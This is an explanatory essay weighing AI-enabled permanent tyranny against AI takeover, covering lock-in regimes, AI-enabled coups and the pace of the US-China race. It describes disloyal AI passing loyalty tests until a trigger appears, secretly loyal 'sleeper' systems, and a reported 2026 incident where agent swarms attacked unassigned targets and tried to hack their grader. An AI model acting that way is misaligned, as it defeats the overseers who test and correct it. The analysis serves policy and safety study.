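Adding copies works extremely well if their errors are independent, but hardly at all if the copies fail together. It is fair to assume that random bit flips in computer memory are independent, but not that errors in copies of a single mind are, because an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest.

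### Why aims can change when the data do not

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent changes that come from running a program correctly on new information. An AI that governs a country has to keep learning. Error correction would be enough to preserve its aims if they were stored separately from everything that learning changes. But people seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought. If AGI does too, learning something new could shift what it wants.

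The meaning of an aim can also shift. Suppose a founder orders that only his descendants may rule. Centuries later, some claimants have edited genes and others are computer copies of his great-grandchildren. The wording of his order is unchanged, but it is no longer clear who counts as a descendant.

Finnveden and colleagues propose that the regime handle such cases by asking a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift, to judge them. The copy would first have to learn about the modern world, and whoever briefed it could influence its verdict. The regime could therefore start many copies, give each the facts in a different order, and let them criticise one another's briefings. If their verdicts depended on the order, the regime would know something was wrong.

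Most of the regime's AI systems would do narrower work than research and engineering, so it could often reset them to a state it had tested thoroughly. Systems doing research and engineering need to remember what they have learned, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. Those copies would be less likely to be persuaded by a dangerous idea because they had never studied it closely.

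A disloyal AI could pass a regime's tests by behaving well until it saw something its testers could not have produced, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. To guard against this, the regime could supervise its systems closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or use tools that read an AI's reasoning directly. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime willing to devote large resources to such tools would more likely than not be able to develop AGI that it understood well, though they are quite uncertain.

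If all this failed, a regime could forbid the kinds of thinking that cause drift. It could give most AI systems narrow jobs and let none of them study ethics. It could even stop technological progress, so that no situation arose that the founder had not considered. But technology is hard to separate from philosophy, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises questions about what matters. A regime that froze technology too early might also never be able to leave Earth.

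Finnveden and colleagues accept that institutions that think hard about philosophy might all end up with similar values, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to do this could keep arbitrary aims for ever. The most durable tyrannies would then be the most closed-minded, and they would also miss out on the most moral progress. If the AI systems that enforce a regime's rule have interests, testing, resetting and watching them in this way could amount to the digital totalitarianism that Clare describes, and the regime's enforcers would be among its victims.

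### Replacing loyal people and stopping rivals

A regime whose aims never changed could still fall if its soldiers mutinied or its workers went on strike. In the scenario Finnveden and colleagues describe, loyal AGI does every task the regime needs to survive, including commanding the army, generating power, making goods and running the administration. Subjects could then seriously harm the regime only by attacking it, since it would no longer depend on their cooperation.

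To prevent attacks, the regime could assign one AGI to watch each person. In 2022, computing power that was, on one estimate, at least roughly equal to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, seven times the world's annual output. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would be about $400 a person after thirty years, roughly three times Bostrom's estimate for his freedom tags. Chips are approaching physical limits, so prices may fall more slowly, but AGI might also make the world much richer.

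Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power of similar strength, or settling parts of space it did not control. It probably would not need to watch everybody. The researchers' largest doubt is about computer security, because a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do less damage in a divided one.

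Like 80,000 Hours, Finnveden and colleagues think a regime this secure would have little need for censorship, so it would not have to be totalitarian unless its founder's aims required it. MacAskill expects a dictator with AGI to design most of the beings in his society, including their preferences, so that they sincerely support him. Such a ruler could do without surveillance and still control his subjects more completely than any totalitarian regime has.

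Ordinary human subjects might be less predictable, because over a million years, or about 40,000 generations, they could evolve, perhaps towards resisting authority. But a regime with advanced biotechnology could genetically edit out that tendency, or improve its surveillance enough to control people anyway.

Natural disasters would threaten a human regime over such periods. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which adds up to a 63% chance over a million years. An AI regime would be harder to destroy because it could not catch a biological disease, and it could use nuclear power if an asteroid or a volcanic eruption blocked sunlight for several years.

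### The conditions and how confident the case is

The argument requires AGI, a way to align it with the regime's aims, and a power so dominant that nobody can challenge it. A large majority of the world's military and economic powers could establish that dominance by agreement. Alignment is still unsolved, and Finnveden and colleagues note that failing to solve it would more likely lead to rule by misaligned AI than to a world still run by humans.

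They think a regime could make do with an easier version of alignment than the one most researchers worry about. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, since a dominant regime could ban faster competitors. It also wouldn't need to match the founder's values exactly, because a slightly inaccurate copy that never hands over power could preserve those values better than a long line of human heirs. But this easier version only helps a regime that already dominates. While rivals are still racing, a ruler who insisted on slow, thoroughly tested AI might lose to one who didn't.

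They consider the arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of change. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could avoid new ideas by stagnating.

To last billions or trillions of years, a regime would have to develop space travel, survive unpredictable physical events, and perhaps contend with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They would put at least 20% on its being feasible at all. This estimate covers whether somebody could build such a society, not whether anyone will.

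These claims go far beyond the historical record. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of falling of about 1 in 1.4 million, roughly 36,000 times lower than the 2.5% typical of past totalitarian regimes. Finnveden and colleagues reply that past instability is weak evidence because AGI would remove its causes. That seems right about the causes historians know of. But a risk of one in a million per year is too small for anybody to notice in advance, and a single overlooked cause of that size would probably end the regime within a few million years.

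### Competition between regimes

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI could lock in societies for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called lock-in one of the two weakest points of his case and described his earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the longer argument with Finnveden and Shulman.

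Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of the things that have destabilised societies, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters, and rulers' ignorance of what is going on. He is much less sure that it could remove competition between societies, because a government with perfect control at home can still lose a war. *AGI and Lock-in* does not resolve this doubt, because it assumes that one power already dominates.

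He suggests some ways competition might end anyway. The first country to automate science could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress within months. The great powers might foresee this and agree to divide the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

MacAskill adds that treaties could last if AGI enforced them. Two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, and each could inspect the other's systems to confirm this. They would need to be able to read an AI's goals much better than anyone can now. He also thinks one country could lock in its own institutions without dominating the world, as long as it kept its share of power.

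Several autocracies could therefore each be secure at home but not against one another. Amodei fears a world of this kind, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because no population would have powerful AI of its own to resist with. If two such regimes could not fall from within, but there were a 0.1% chance each year of a war that destroyed one of them, there would be a 50% chance of both lasting about 700 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of both lasting 10,000 years.

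If one of these regimes fell and the other took over, the subjects of the fallen regime would gain very little. The war would leave one autocracy with no rival, which is the condition Finnveden and colleagues require for extreme stability. Instability between autocracies may thus lead to permanent totalitarianism. The outcome would be better if the war destroyed both governments' AI systems, or if a free country survived and won. Amodei also doubts that a balance of power would last, because each generation of AI helps build the next and a small lead could grow.

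Competition might change the regimes even if none of them fell. A government that spent a third of its output on monuments to its founder would tend to lose ground to one that spent it on weapons. Karnofsky thinks this could lead to a predictable future in which the most aggressive and hard-working beings populate most of the galaxy. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, and it might be terrible. But if AI systems work equally well for any aim, a regime with strange beliefs might compete as effectively as a pragmatic one, as long as it put off spending on those beliefs until it had won.

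### Whether such a regime would decay

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks people exaggerate how stable an immortal power would be. He points out that cities, firms and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. People also change their values within a lifetime, and software, which can last forever in principle, consistently "rots" in practice. Hanson also doubts that any one power will take over the world, and expects that if one did, it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

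The point about aliens hardly matters for a regime on Earth, which is likely to become uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years anyway. Decay is the more serious objection, which Hanson develops in *Will World Government Rot?*. As programmers adapt software to new hardware and customers, they make its parts depend on one another more, until starting again is cheaper than changing it further. Laws grow more tangled in the same way. Old firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries innovate much less when a few firms dominate them. Hanson asks whether a world government would behave like an open market, which keeps renewing itself, or like a single ageing firm. He also cites a 2023 survival analysis of premodern societies by Marten Scheffer and colleagues as evidence that states decay with age.

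Much of this decay comes from adapting to change, so a regime that stopped change would avoid some of it. A regime could also replace a tangled system with an early version it had kept and tested, which no empire could do with its bureaucracy. But the early version would suit only the conditions of its time. A regime that kept growing and settling new planets would have to keep adapting, so Hanson's argument applies much more strongly to an expanding empire than to a stagnant Earth.

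Decay also doesn't bring down a government by itself. Failing empires had neighbours and rebels ready to replace them, while a dominant AI regime might have neither. It could then grow poorer and more incompetent for thousands of years and still hold power, as Caplan expected of a totalitarian world government. The danger to the regime would be a failure that hit all its systems at once, which uniform software under a single authority makes more likely. A regime could guard against this by running several different kinds of AI, but these would be more likely to disagree about what the founder wanted.

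### Whether a ruler would want it

A ruler who makes his aims unchangeable gives up the power to change them himself. Finnveden and colleagues say that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could not later revise. If so, rulers would build regimes that only they could change, and the succession problem would return whenever a ruler died.

An immortal ruler would have no successor. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. Finnveden and colleagues see a problem with using human copies, because people care about their own happiness as well as shared goals. Each copy of Stalin would also remember being in charge and know what the others were capable of. A ruler would probably be safer with AI systems that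 had never wanted power for themselves.

He could also make his own opinions permanent. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that a zealot might make himself incapable of doubting his religion or party. Social pressure could lead many others to do the same to prove their loyalty. A ruler who did this would not regret freezing his wishes, because he could no longer have different ones.

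A regime might also become permanent without a single decision to make it so. A ruler could first make his regime stable enough to last a few decades, then extend that as the technology improved and he became surer of what he wanted. Finnveden and colleagues think rulers would have a selfish reason to begin, because AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that a human leader might see centuries' worth of upheaval within his own lifetime. Once he had made the regime stable enough to survive that, making it last a hundred times longer might take little more effort.

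Even if few rulers want permanence, there may be many chances for one to achieve it. Karnofsky observes that a society that avoids lock-in can always choose it later, whereas a society that chooses it may never be able to reverse the decision. If a permanent tyranny had a 0.01% chance of arising each year and nothing else could intervene, the chance of one arising within 10,000 years would be about 63%.

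Free institutions might also become permanent, though. Suppose the yearly chance of permanent tyranny is 0.01% and the yearly chance that free societies become permanently secure is 0.04%. One or the other will happen eventually, and the chance that it is tyranny is 20%. Halving the yearly chance of tyranny would reduce the 20% to about 11%.

Some of the people most worried about lock-in want to make certain institutions permanent. MacAskill has argued that societies may need to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to prevent a worse and more thorough lock-in of values. But in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he warned against fixing today's best guesses about utopia, which may contain errors nobody can yet see. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) proposes adapting existing liberal institutions to the far future instead of designing radically new ones.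 Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to limit competition and protect a long period of reflection could itself become a permanent regime.

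## How the two dangers feed or exclude each other

Anyone who wanted to make an institution permanent, whether a secret police or a free press, would need AI that keeps doing what its builders intended. If nobody learns to make powerful AI reliable in this way, no dictator can use it to rule forever, but the AI itself may take over. Learning to do so would make an AI takeover much less likely, but it would also give whoever controls the AI workers and soldiers who never refuse an order.

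Amodei treats the two dangers separately in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but his thought experiment shows a link between them. He imagines that a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. One fear is that the country has hostile aims of its own. Another is that a dictator or a rogue company built and controls it. The country can't be both hostile and obedient to its builder, so evidence for one fear is usually evidence against the other.

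Which danger is greater depends on whether the AI does what its controllers want and on how many people share control.

| Who controls the most powerful AI | AI that does what its controllers want | AI with goals its makers did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group | Human takeover, which could become a permanent tyranny | AI takeover, perhaps behind a human figurehead for a while |
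| Many people who check one another | Neither, unless somebody escapes the checks | AI takeover, though more people could notice and stop it |

Alignment research makes AI systems less likely to have unintended goals, but it doesn't change how many people share control of them. A world that solved alignment while one government or company held all the strongest AI would have replaced the risk of AI takeover with the risk of permanent totalitarianism.

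Both dangers also depend on what developers train the AI to do. A dictator would want an AI that does whatever its user asks. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues for more work on giving AI good values, because rulers will rely on its advice and such an AI would push back against selfish plans. If it took power anyway, it might leave people a flourishing society on Earth and use only the resources of space for itself.

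### Whether a dictator could rely on his AI

In 2026 several AI systems went beyond what anyone had authorised. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the worst incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked unassigned targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

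A dictator who used agents like these as his secret police could not rely on tests of their loyalty, because they might tamper with the tests. They might also attack a country he did not want to fight, or arrest officials he needed. Having many copies vote, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, would not protect him much, because these agents worked together.

The incidents are weaker evidence about the distant future. The agents came from one period's training methods, and a regime that already dominated the world could spend decades developing better ones, though a ruler who still had rivals could not wait that long. The agents' readiness to sacrifice themselves is also what a dictator would want from soldiers, if he could make them do it for him.

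If a regime falls because its AI turns on the ruler, the AI takes over and the people remain unfree. Suppose the chance of this is 1% a year and nothing else threatens the regime. The regime then has an even chance of lasting 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union did, but humanity might never recover its freedom after the takeover. Unreliable AI therefore makes permanent totalitarianism less likely without reducing the chance of a permanent catastrophe by nearly as much.

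### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that a coup and an AI takeover could follow almost the same steps. In both, people develop superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In a takeover, a misaligned AI seizes power for itself, while in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it. Davidson et al. think the coup risk is comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

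In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how coups work without AI. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another. A plotter therefore has to convince the army that he has already won. He might capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support him, or gather the generals and tell them they have all agreed to a coup, when none of them dares to object. He can succeed with a tenth of the army, because the rest don't know how many of their colleagues oppose him.

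An "executive coup" is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters until nothing can check him, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks mature democracies are fairly robust against military coups but less so against executive coups.

Both kinds of plotter need other people to cooperate. Davidson says a military government in Ghana became so unpopular that it handed power back. Davidson and colleagues name three ways AI that surpassed the best human experts could remove this need for cooperation.

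A leader could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to him. American soldiers would be very reluctant to help a president break the law, but Davidson thinks current law might allow programming military robots simply to obey him. AI workers could also replace strikers, and eventually even the leader's own supporters.

The head of an AI company could also order its AI to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until armies and governments were using AI that served him. Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Davidson adds that secret loyalty in 10% of the military's AI would be enough to win a constitutional crisis if the other 90% did nothing.

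Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use millions of copies of them to design weapons, plan strategy, find legal loopholes or hack the army's robots, while their opponents had nothing comparable.

The paper's short story combines all three. In 2030 the US government puts all advanced AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Then, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has this AI build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. No outside body is advanced enough to detect the loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

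The story assumes that every generation passes on the loyalty correctly. If each had a 99% chance of doing so, the loyalty would have about an 82% chance of surviving twenty generations. In the other 18% of cases, Reeves would be surrounding the White House with robots whose real goals he didn't know.

A coup of this kind would take over one country, and its leader might rule mildly or lose power later. But Davidson and colleagues think the best way to take over the world may be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI, so a coup in the United States would be much more dangerous than most past coups.

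### When a human takeover prevents an AI takeover

In a footnote to the report's announcement, Davidson wrote that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A commenter disagreed, arguing that much of the risk of AI takeover comes from rivals racing one another and that a successful coup might end the race. If the coup destroyed a tenth of the future's value but prevented an AI takeover that would have destroyed all of it, the commenter wrote, it could be the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and preventing it would be a mistake.

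The disagreement comes down to two numbers. Count the loss from an AI takeover as 1 and the loss from a human takeover as r. Suppose some measure raises the probability of a human takeover by a small amount e. In a share s of those extra human takeovers, AI would otherwise have taken over, and in the rest there would have been no takeover at all. The extra human takeovers add e × r to the expected loss, and the averted AI takeovers subtract e × s. The expected loss therefore changes by

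e × (r − s)

The measure helps if s is larger than r. If e is two percentage points, r is 0.1 and s is 0.3, the human takeovers reduce the future's value by 0.2% and the averted AI takeovers save 0.6%, a net gain of 0.4%. If s is only 0.05, the averted AI takeovers save 0.1%, and the measure does harm. If r is 1 or more, the measure never helps, because s is a share and can't exceed 1. Davidson is inclined to think r is above 1. For a measure that prevents coups, the signs are reversed, so it helps if r is larger than s.

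The commenter assumed that human takeovers would replace AI takeovers and free futures in proportion to how likely each was, which makes s roughly the probability of AI takeover. On that assumption, anyone who sets r at 0.1 and puts the probability of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a higher chance of a coup.

Finnveden answered that s is probably much smaller. He agreed that little risk of AI takeover would remain after a successful coup, because the race inside the country would be over and everybody would know that the AI had been able to take over a country and had handed power to the person who asked for it. But most people oppose a coup leader's plan, so he can't let them supervise the AI and has to trust it without anyone else checking it. Misaligned AI could easily keep the power for itself. If it didn't, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely even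 without the coup.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that in 30 of 100 coup attempts the AI is misaligned and would have taken over without the coup, while in the other 70 it is loyal and people would otherwise have stayed free. When a plotter uses misaligned AI, the AI ends up in power nine times out of ten. Humans therefore take over in 73 cases, 70 with loyal AI and 3 with misaligned AI. Only those 3 replace an AI takeover, so s is 3/73, or about 0.04, even though AI would have taken over in 30% of cases without the coups. With r at 0.1, the coups do harm.

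The share can be negative. Suppose that in 10 of the 70 cases the AI is misaligned, but ordinary supervision would have contained it. The plotter removes the supervision, and the AI takes power in 9 of the 10. There are now 64 human takeovers, and the coups have caused 9 AI takeovers and averted 3, so both catastrophes have become more likely.

Another participant doubted that a successful coup would be good evidence of alignment, since a misaligned AI might find it convenient to rule through a human for a while and discard him later. The participant also thought a country that had failed to prevent a coup, which almost nobody wants, had probably neglected basic alignment work too. Finnveden replied that if the AI were almost certain to end up in control, whether to call the event a human or an AI takeover would be a matter of definition. Either way, such coups would prevent few AI takeovers.

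The international race is harder to dismiss. Finnveden thought that a country with a large lead could soon end the race after a coup, but accepted that this argument fails if the race is close. A coup in one of two evenly matched countries could add a dictator without changing the risk of AI takeover.

Measures against coups may still raise the chance of an AI takeover, and Finnveden accepted that anyone who puts r at 0.1 must check how each measure affects that chance. They must also specify which human takeovers r describes. Many would be mild or temporary, so the average human takeover could have an r of 0.1 while a permanent totalitarian regime had an r near 1.

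### Staying ahead of autocracies or slowing down with them

Democracies already face a version of this trade-off. If they slow AI development, researchers will have more time to make AI safe, but an autocracy may catch up and become more likely to dominate the world.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He would slow the growth in AI's capabilities without stopping the training of new models. First, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees would work inside each leading company, and Anthropic has committed to this. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with autocracies. He thinks an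 extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

He also wants to keep the American lead. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay calls for controls on chip exports, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Anthropic, which has argued for export controls in more detail, says that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but are held back by a lack of computing power, and that they have kept close to the American ones by exploiting loopholes in the controls. It fears that the Communist Party would use advanced AI to cement its rule. Forethought sees another benefit in a long lead, which is that it would let a country slow down at the most dangerous moment.

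Slowing down may avert an AI takeover without putting a tyranny in its place. For this choice, s in the trade-off rule must therefore be the number of AI takeovers averted for each permanent tyranny added, rather than a share. That number can be well above 1, so slowing down can be worthwhile even if r is 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down makes an autocracy 10 percentage points more likely to lead when AI becomes decisive. Suppose also that the leader has a 30% chance of dominating the world, that its AI has a 50% chance of staying loyal, and that half of such regimes become permanent tyrannies. Slowing down then adds 0.75 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny. With r at 1, it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of AI takeover by more than 0.75 points, for example from 20% to 19%.

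If slowing down makes an autocratic lead 40 percentage points more likely, and the other three chances are 80%, 90% and 80%, the added risk is about 23 percentage points. Slowing down would then not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole 20% risk of AI takeover.

Of these numbers, the size of the lead has the best evidence. Chinese models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, puts the gap at six to nine months and concludes that every month counts.

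The gap between American and Chinese AI is small partly because China learns from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about that much longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. A country with 16 times as much computing power as its rival could give up three-quarters of it and still have four times as much.

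Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that its direction is uncertain. It predicts that China will do better at putting AI to work in factories and weapons, which laws about training would hardly affect. If these estimates are right, the first set of numbers is closer to the truth. But they apply only to a modest slowdown. A long halt that China ignored would use up any American lead, and it would do little to prevent an AI takeover, because the dangerous system could come from China.

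Some critics reject any slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorses Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in model quality is far from military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies. If AI did become strong enough to outweigh these, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

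An autocracy might also fail to align its AI, so the harder someone thinks alignment is, the less they should worry about who is ahead in AI.

Export controls might also provoke China to take more risks. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that includes the gap between the rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. That outcome ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper criticises Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing. In the model, a larger winner's advantage also leaves less room for an agreement that both sides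 would rationally accept, which is why talk of winner-takes-all does damage.

The Chinese reaction gives this some support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also objects to treating the race as one that only one country can win. But chip controls might be worth some resentment if they gain the time that Forethought hopes for.

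Verifying an agreement would be difficult too. Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on SALT, the Cold War agreements that limited missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, Lambert similarly says that nobody can measure the frontier. Inspectors inside data centres might detect more than satellites, but a government would have to let them in.

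The Center for American Progress still urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to discuss their shared fear of losing control of AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development, without expecting a treaty.

The American lead also has dangers. Forethought warns that even a democracy might become autocratic once its army and economy no longer need people. It would prefer that several companies or a coalition of democracies share the lead. It also suggests that the United States could offer to respect China's sovereignty and guarantee it a share of the benefits, since a certain 80% of very large benefits is better than an 80% chance of all of them. One reader of Davidson and colleagues worried about everyone who would have no say over the winning AI. If a government controlled it, that would be everyone outside the country, even without a coup.

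Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the pace to the companies. Amodei is not a neutral judge of how fast everyone should go, because his company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among a few companies to limit progress could also entrench them, and exclusive control by a few is one of the conditions for a coup. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Anthropic's strategy because its race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race too. Its example may improve their safety practices, but he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

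### Measures that lower both risks

Some measures avoid the trade-off because they make both kinds of takeover harder. Davidson and colleagues recommend several.

| Measure | Effect on a human takeover | Effect on an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits of models, training data and code | Could reveal loyalty to one person | Could reveal goals that nobody intended |
| Security that even senior executives can't bypass | Stops insiders from tampering with a model or using one without safeguards | Makes it harder for misaligned AI to pass its goals to its successors |
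| Military AI from several suppliers | One secret loyalty can't control the whole army | One fault is less likely to affect the whole army |
| Openness about capabilities and large uses of computing | Outsiders can see when a few people have exclusive access | Outsiders can see when a system becomes dangerous |
| Clear rules for AI in government and the army | Leaves plotters less room | Leaves misaligned AI less room |

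In the discussion of the trade-off, one participant gave three reasons to expect that measures against coups would also reduce the risk of AI takeover. First, if the winner of the AI race can seize the world, everyone has more reason to race. Second, a misaligned AI could offer ambitious people power in return for influence, much as the conquistadors exploited local rivalries, and this would be harder in a country that prevents illegitimate grabs for power. Third, anyone who attempts a coup is likely to act recklessly, for example by training AI to deceive auditors or carrying out plans they don't fully understand.

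A single centralised project is the main exception. The same participant guessed that it would lower the risk of misalignment but raise the risk of human takeover. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralisation unless other risks made it necessary.

Audits would have to cover training as well as the finished model, because a hidden loyalty enters during training. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access, and OpenAI has promised to let them in too. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may fail to find a hidden loyalty, especially if a company is technically far ahead of them.

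Another proposal is to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, which would include refusing to bypass security or put secret loyalties into other systems. This would restore a protection that is lost when a dictator replaces soldiers who might disobey him with AI. It works best against a sudden and plainly illegal coup. In an executive coup, the leader changes the law step by step, and an AI that obeyed the law would go along with each change. The training would offer little protection in an established dictatorship, where the law is largely whatever the ruler says.

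Refusing may not be enough either, because AI that does nothing in a crisis lets the plotters act unopposed, as in Davidson's example of the loyal 10%. An AI army that defended the constitution would have to judge who the legitimate government was and use force accordingly. If it judged wrongly, the result might be hard to tell from an AI takeover. Requiring human officials from several institutions to approve any use of force would reduce this danger, though a plotter might be able to stop them from giving approval.

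Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, because a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, and because leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear chance of success. Powerful people also have a reason to agree to safeguards early, while none of them knows who would end up in control.

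The methods that let an outside auditor find a hidden loyalty in an AI would also let a dictator check that his own AI was loyal only to him. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a regime's stability depends on such methods. The same research could therefore prevent a coup if independent auditors used it beforehand, or help make the coup permanent if the new ruler obtained it afterwards.

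## How likely each catastrophe is

Neither catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Published estimates are personal judgements, often about different events over different periods. For permanent totalitarianism, they range from 1 in 30,000 to 5%. For AI takeover, 10% has become a common estimate, though individual estimates range from almost zero to near certainty.

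### Clare's calculation

In the article that 80,000 Hours now publishes, Clare estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities:

- a 25% chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible to entrench a regime permanently
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to do so
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

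The product is 0.3125%, or 1 in 320, which Clare rounds to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. He is unsure about all three numbers. He chose 5% for success because a would-be eternal dictator would have to solve hard technical problems, defeat the fierce resistance he expects from the rest of the world, and anticipate every later change that could threaten the regime. The estimate depends partly on that resistance, which would be weaker if people took the 0.3% as a reason to ignore the danger.

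Some readers of the article quoted a much smaller figure, 1 in 30,000, which seems to come from an earlier version. That calculation started with a 10% chance that somebody invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge. It then assumed a 3% chance that a totalitarian state invents the system first, or that the first state to do so becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state entrenches its rule forever. The product is 0.003%, about a hundredth of the current figure. When Clare announced the article in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), he put the chance at "much less than 1%", which fits the smaller figure better, while the current article's "below 1%" is true of both.

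A reader of the earlier version asked why the regime would need a decisive edge at the outset, whether it could begin as a democracy or a company, and what justified the 1%. The current version answers the first two questions fairly well, because any leader or group can make the attempt and can gain the advantage along the way, but the 5% is still a guess.

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, but some can vary more than others. The table varies one number at a time and keeps the other two at Clare's values. The low and high values are illustrative.

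| Assumption | Clare's value | Low value and overall risk | High value and overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology makes permanent rule possible | 25% | 10% gives 0.13% | 75% gives 0.94% |
| Somebody tries | 25% | 10% gives 0.13% | 75% gives 0.94% |
| The attempt succeeds | 5% | 1% gives 0.06% | 50% gives 3.1% |

Even if the technology were certain to exist and somebody were certain to try, the risk would be only 5%, the estimated chance of success. That chance could in principle rise twentyfold, so it affects the estimate more than the other two factors do.

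The 5% may be too low. The calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, but a regime could entrench itself in one great power without one, and Clare thinks this may be the most likely route. It is also unclear whether the 5% covers a single attempt or every attempt in the century. If ten rulers tried and each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 40%, and the overall risk would be 2.5%. However, no totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world, even briefly.

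### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Clare says he estimated his 5% this way. But this is hard to do, because a world in which a dictator can and does attempt permanent rule would be very different from the present one.

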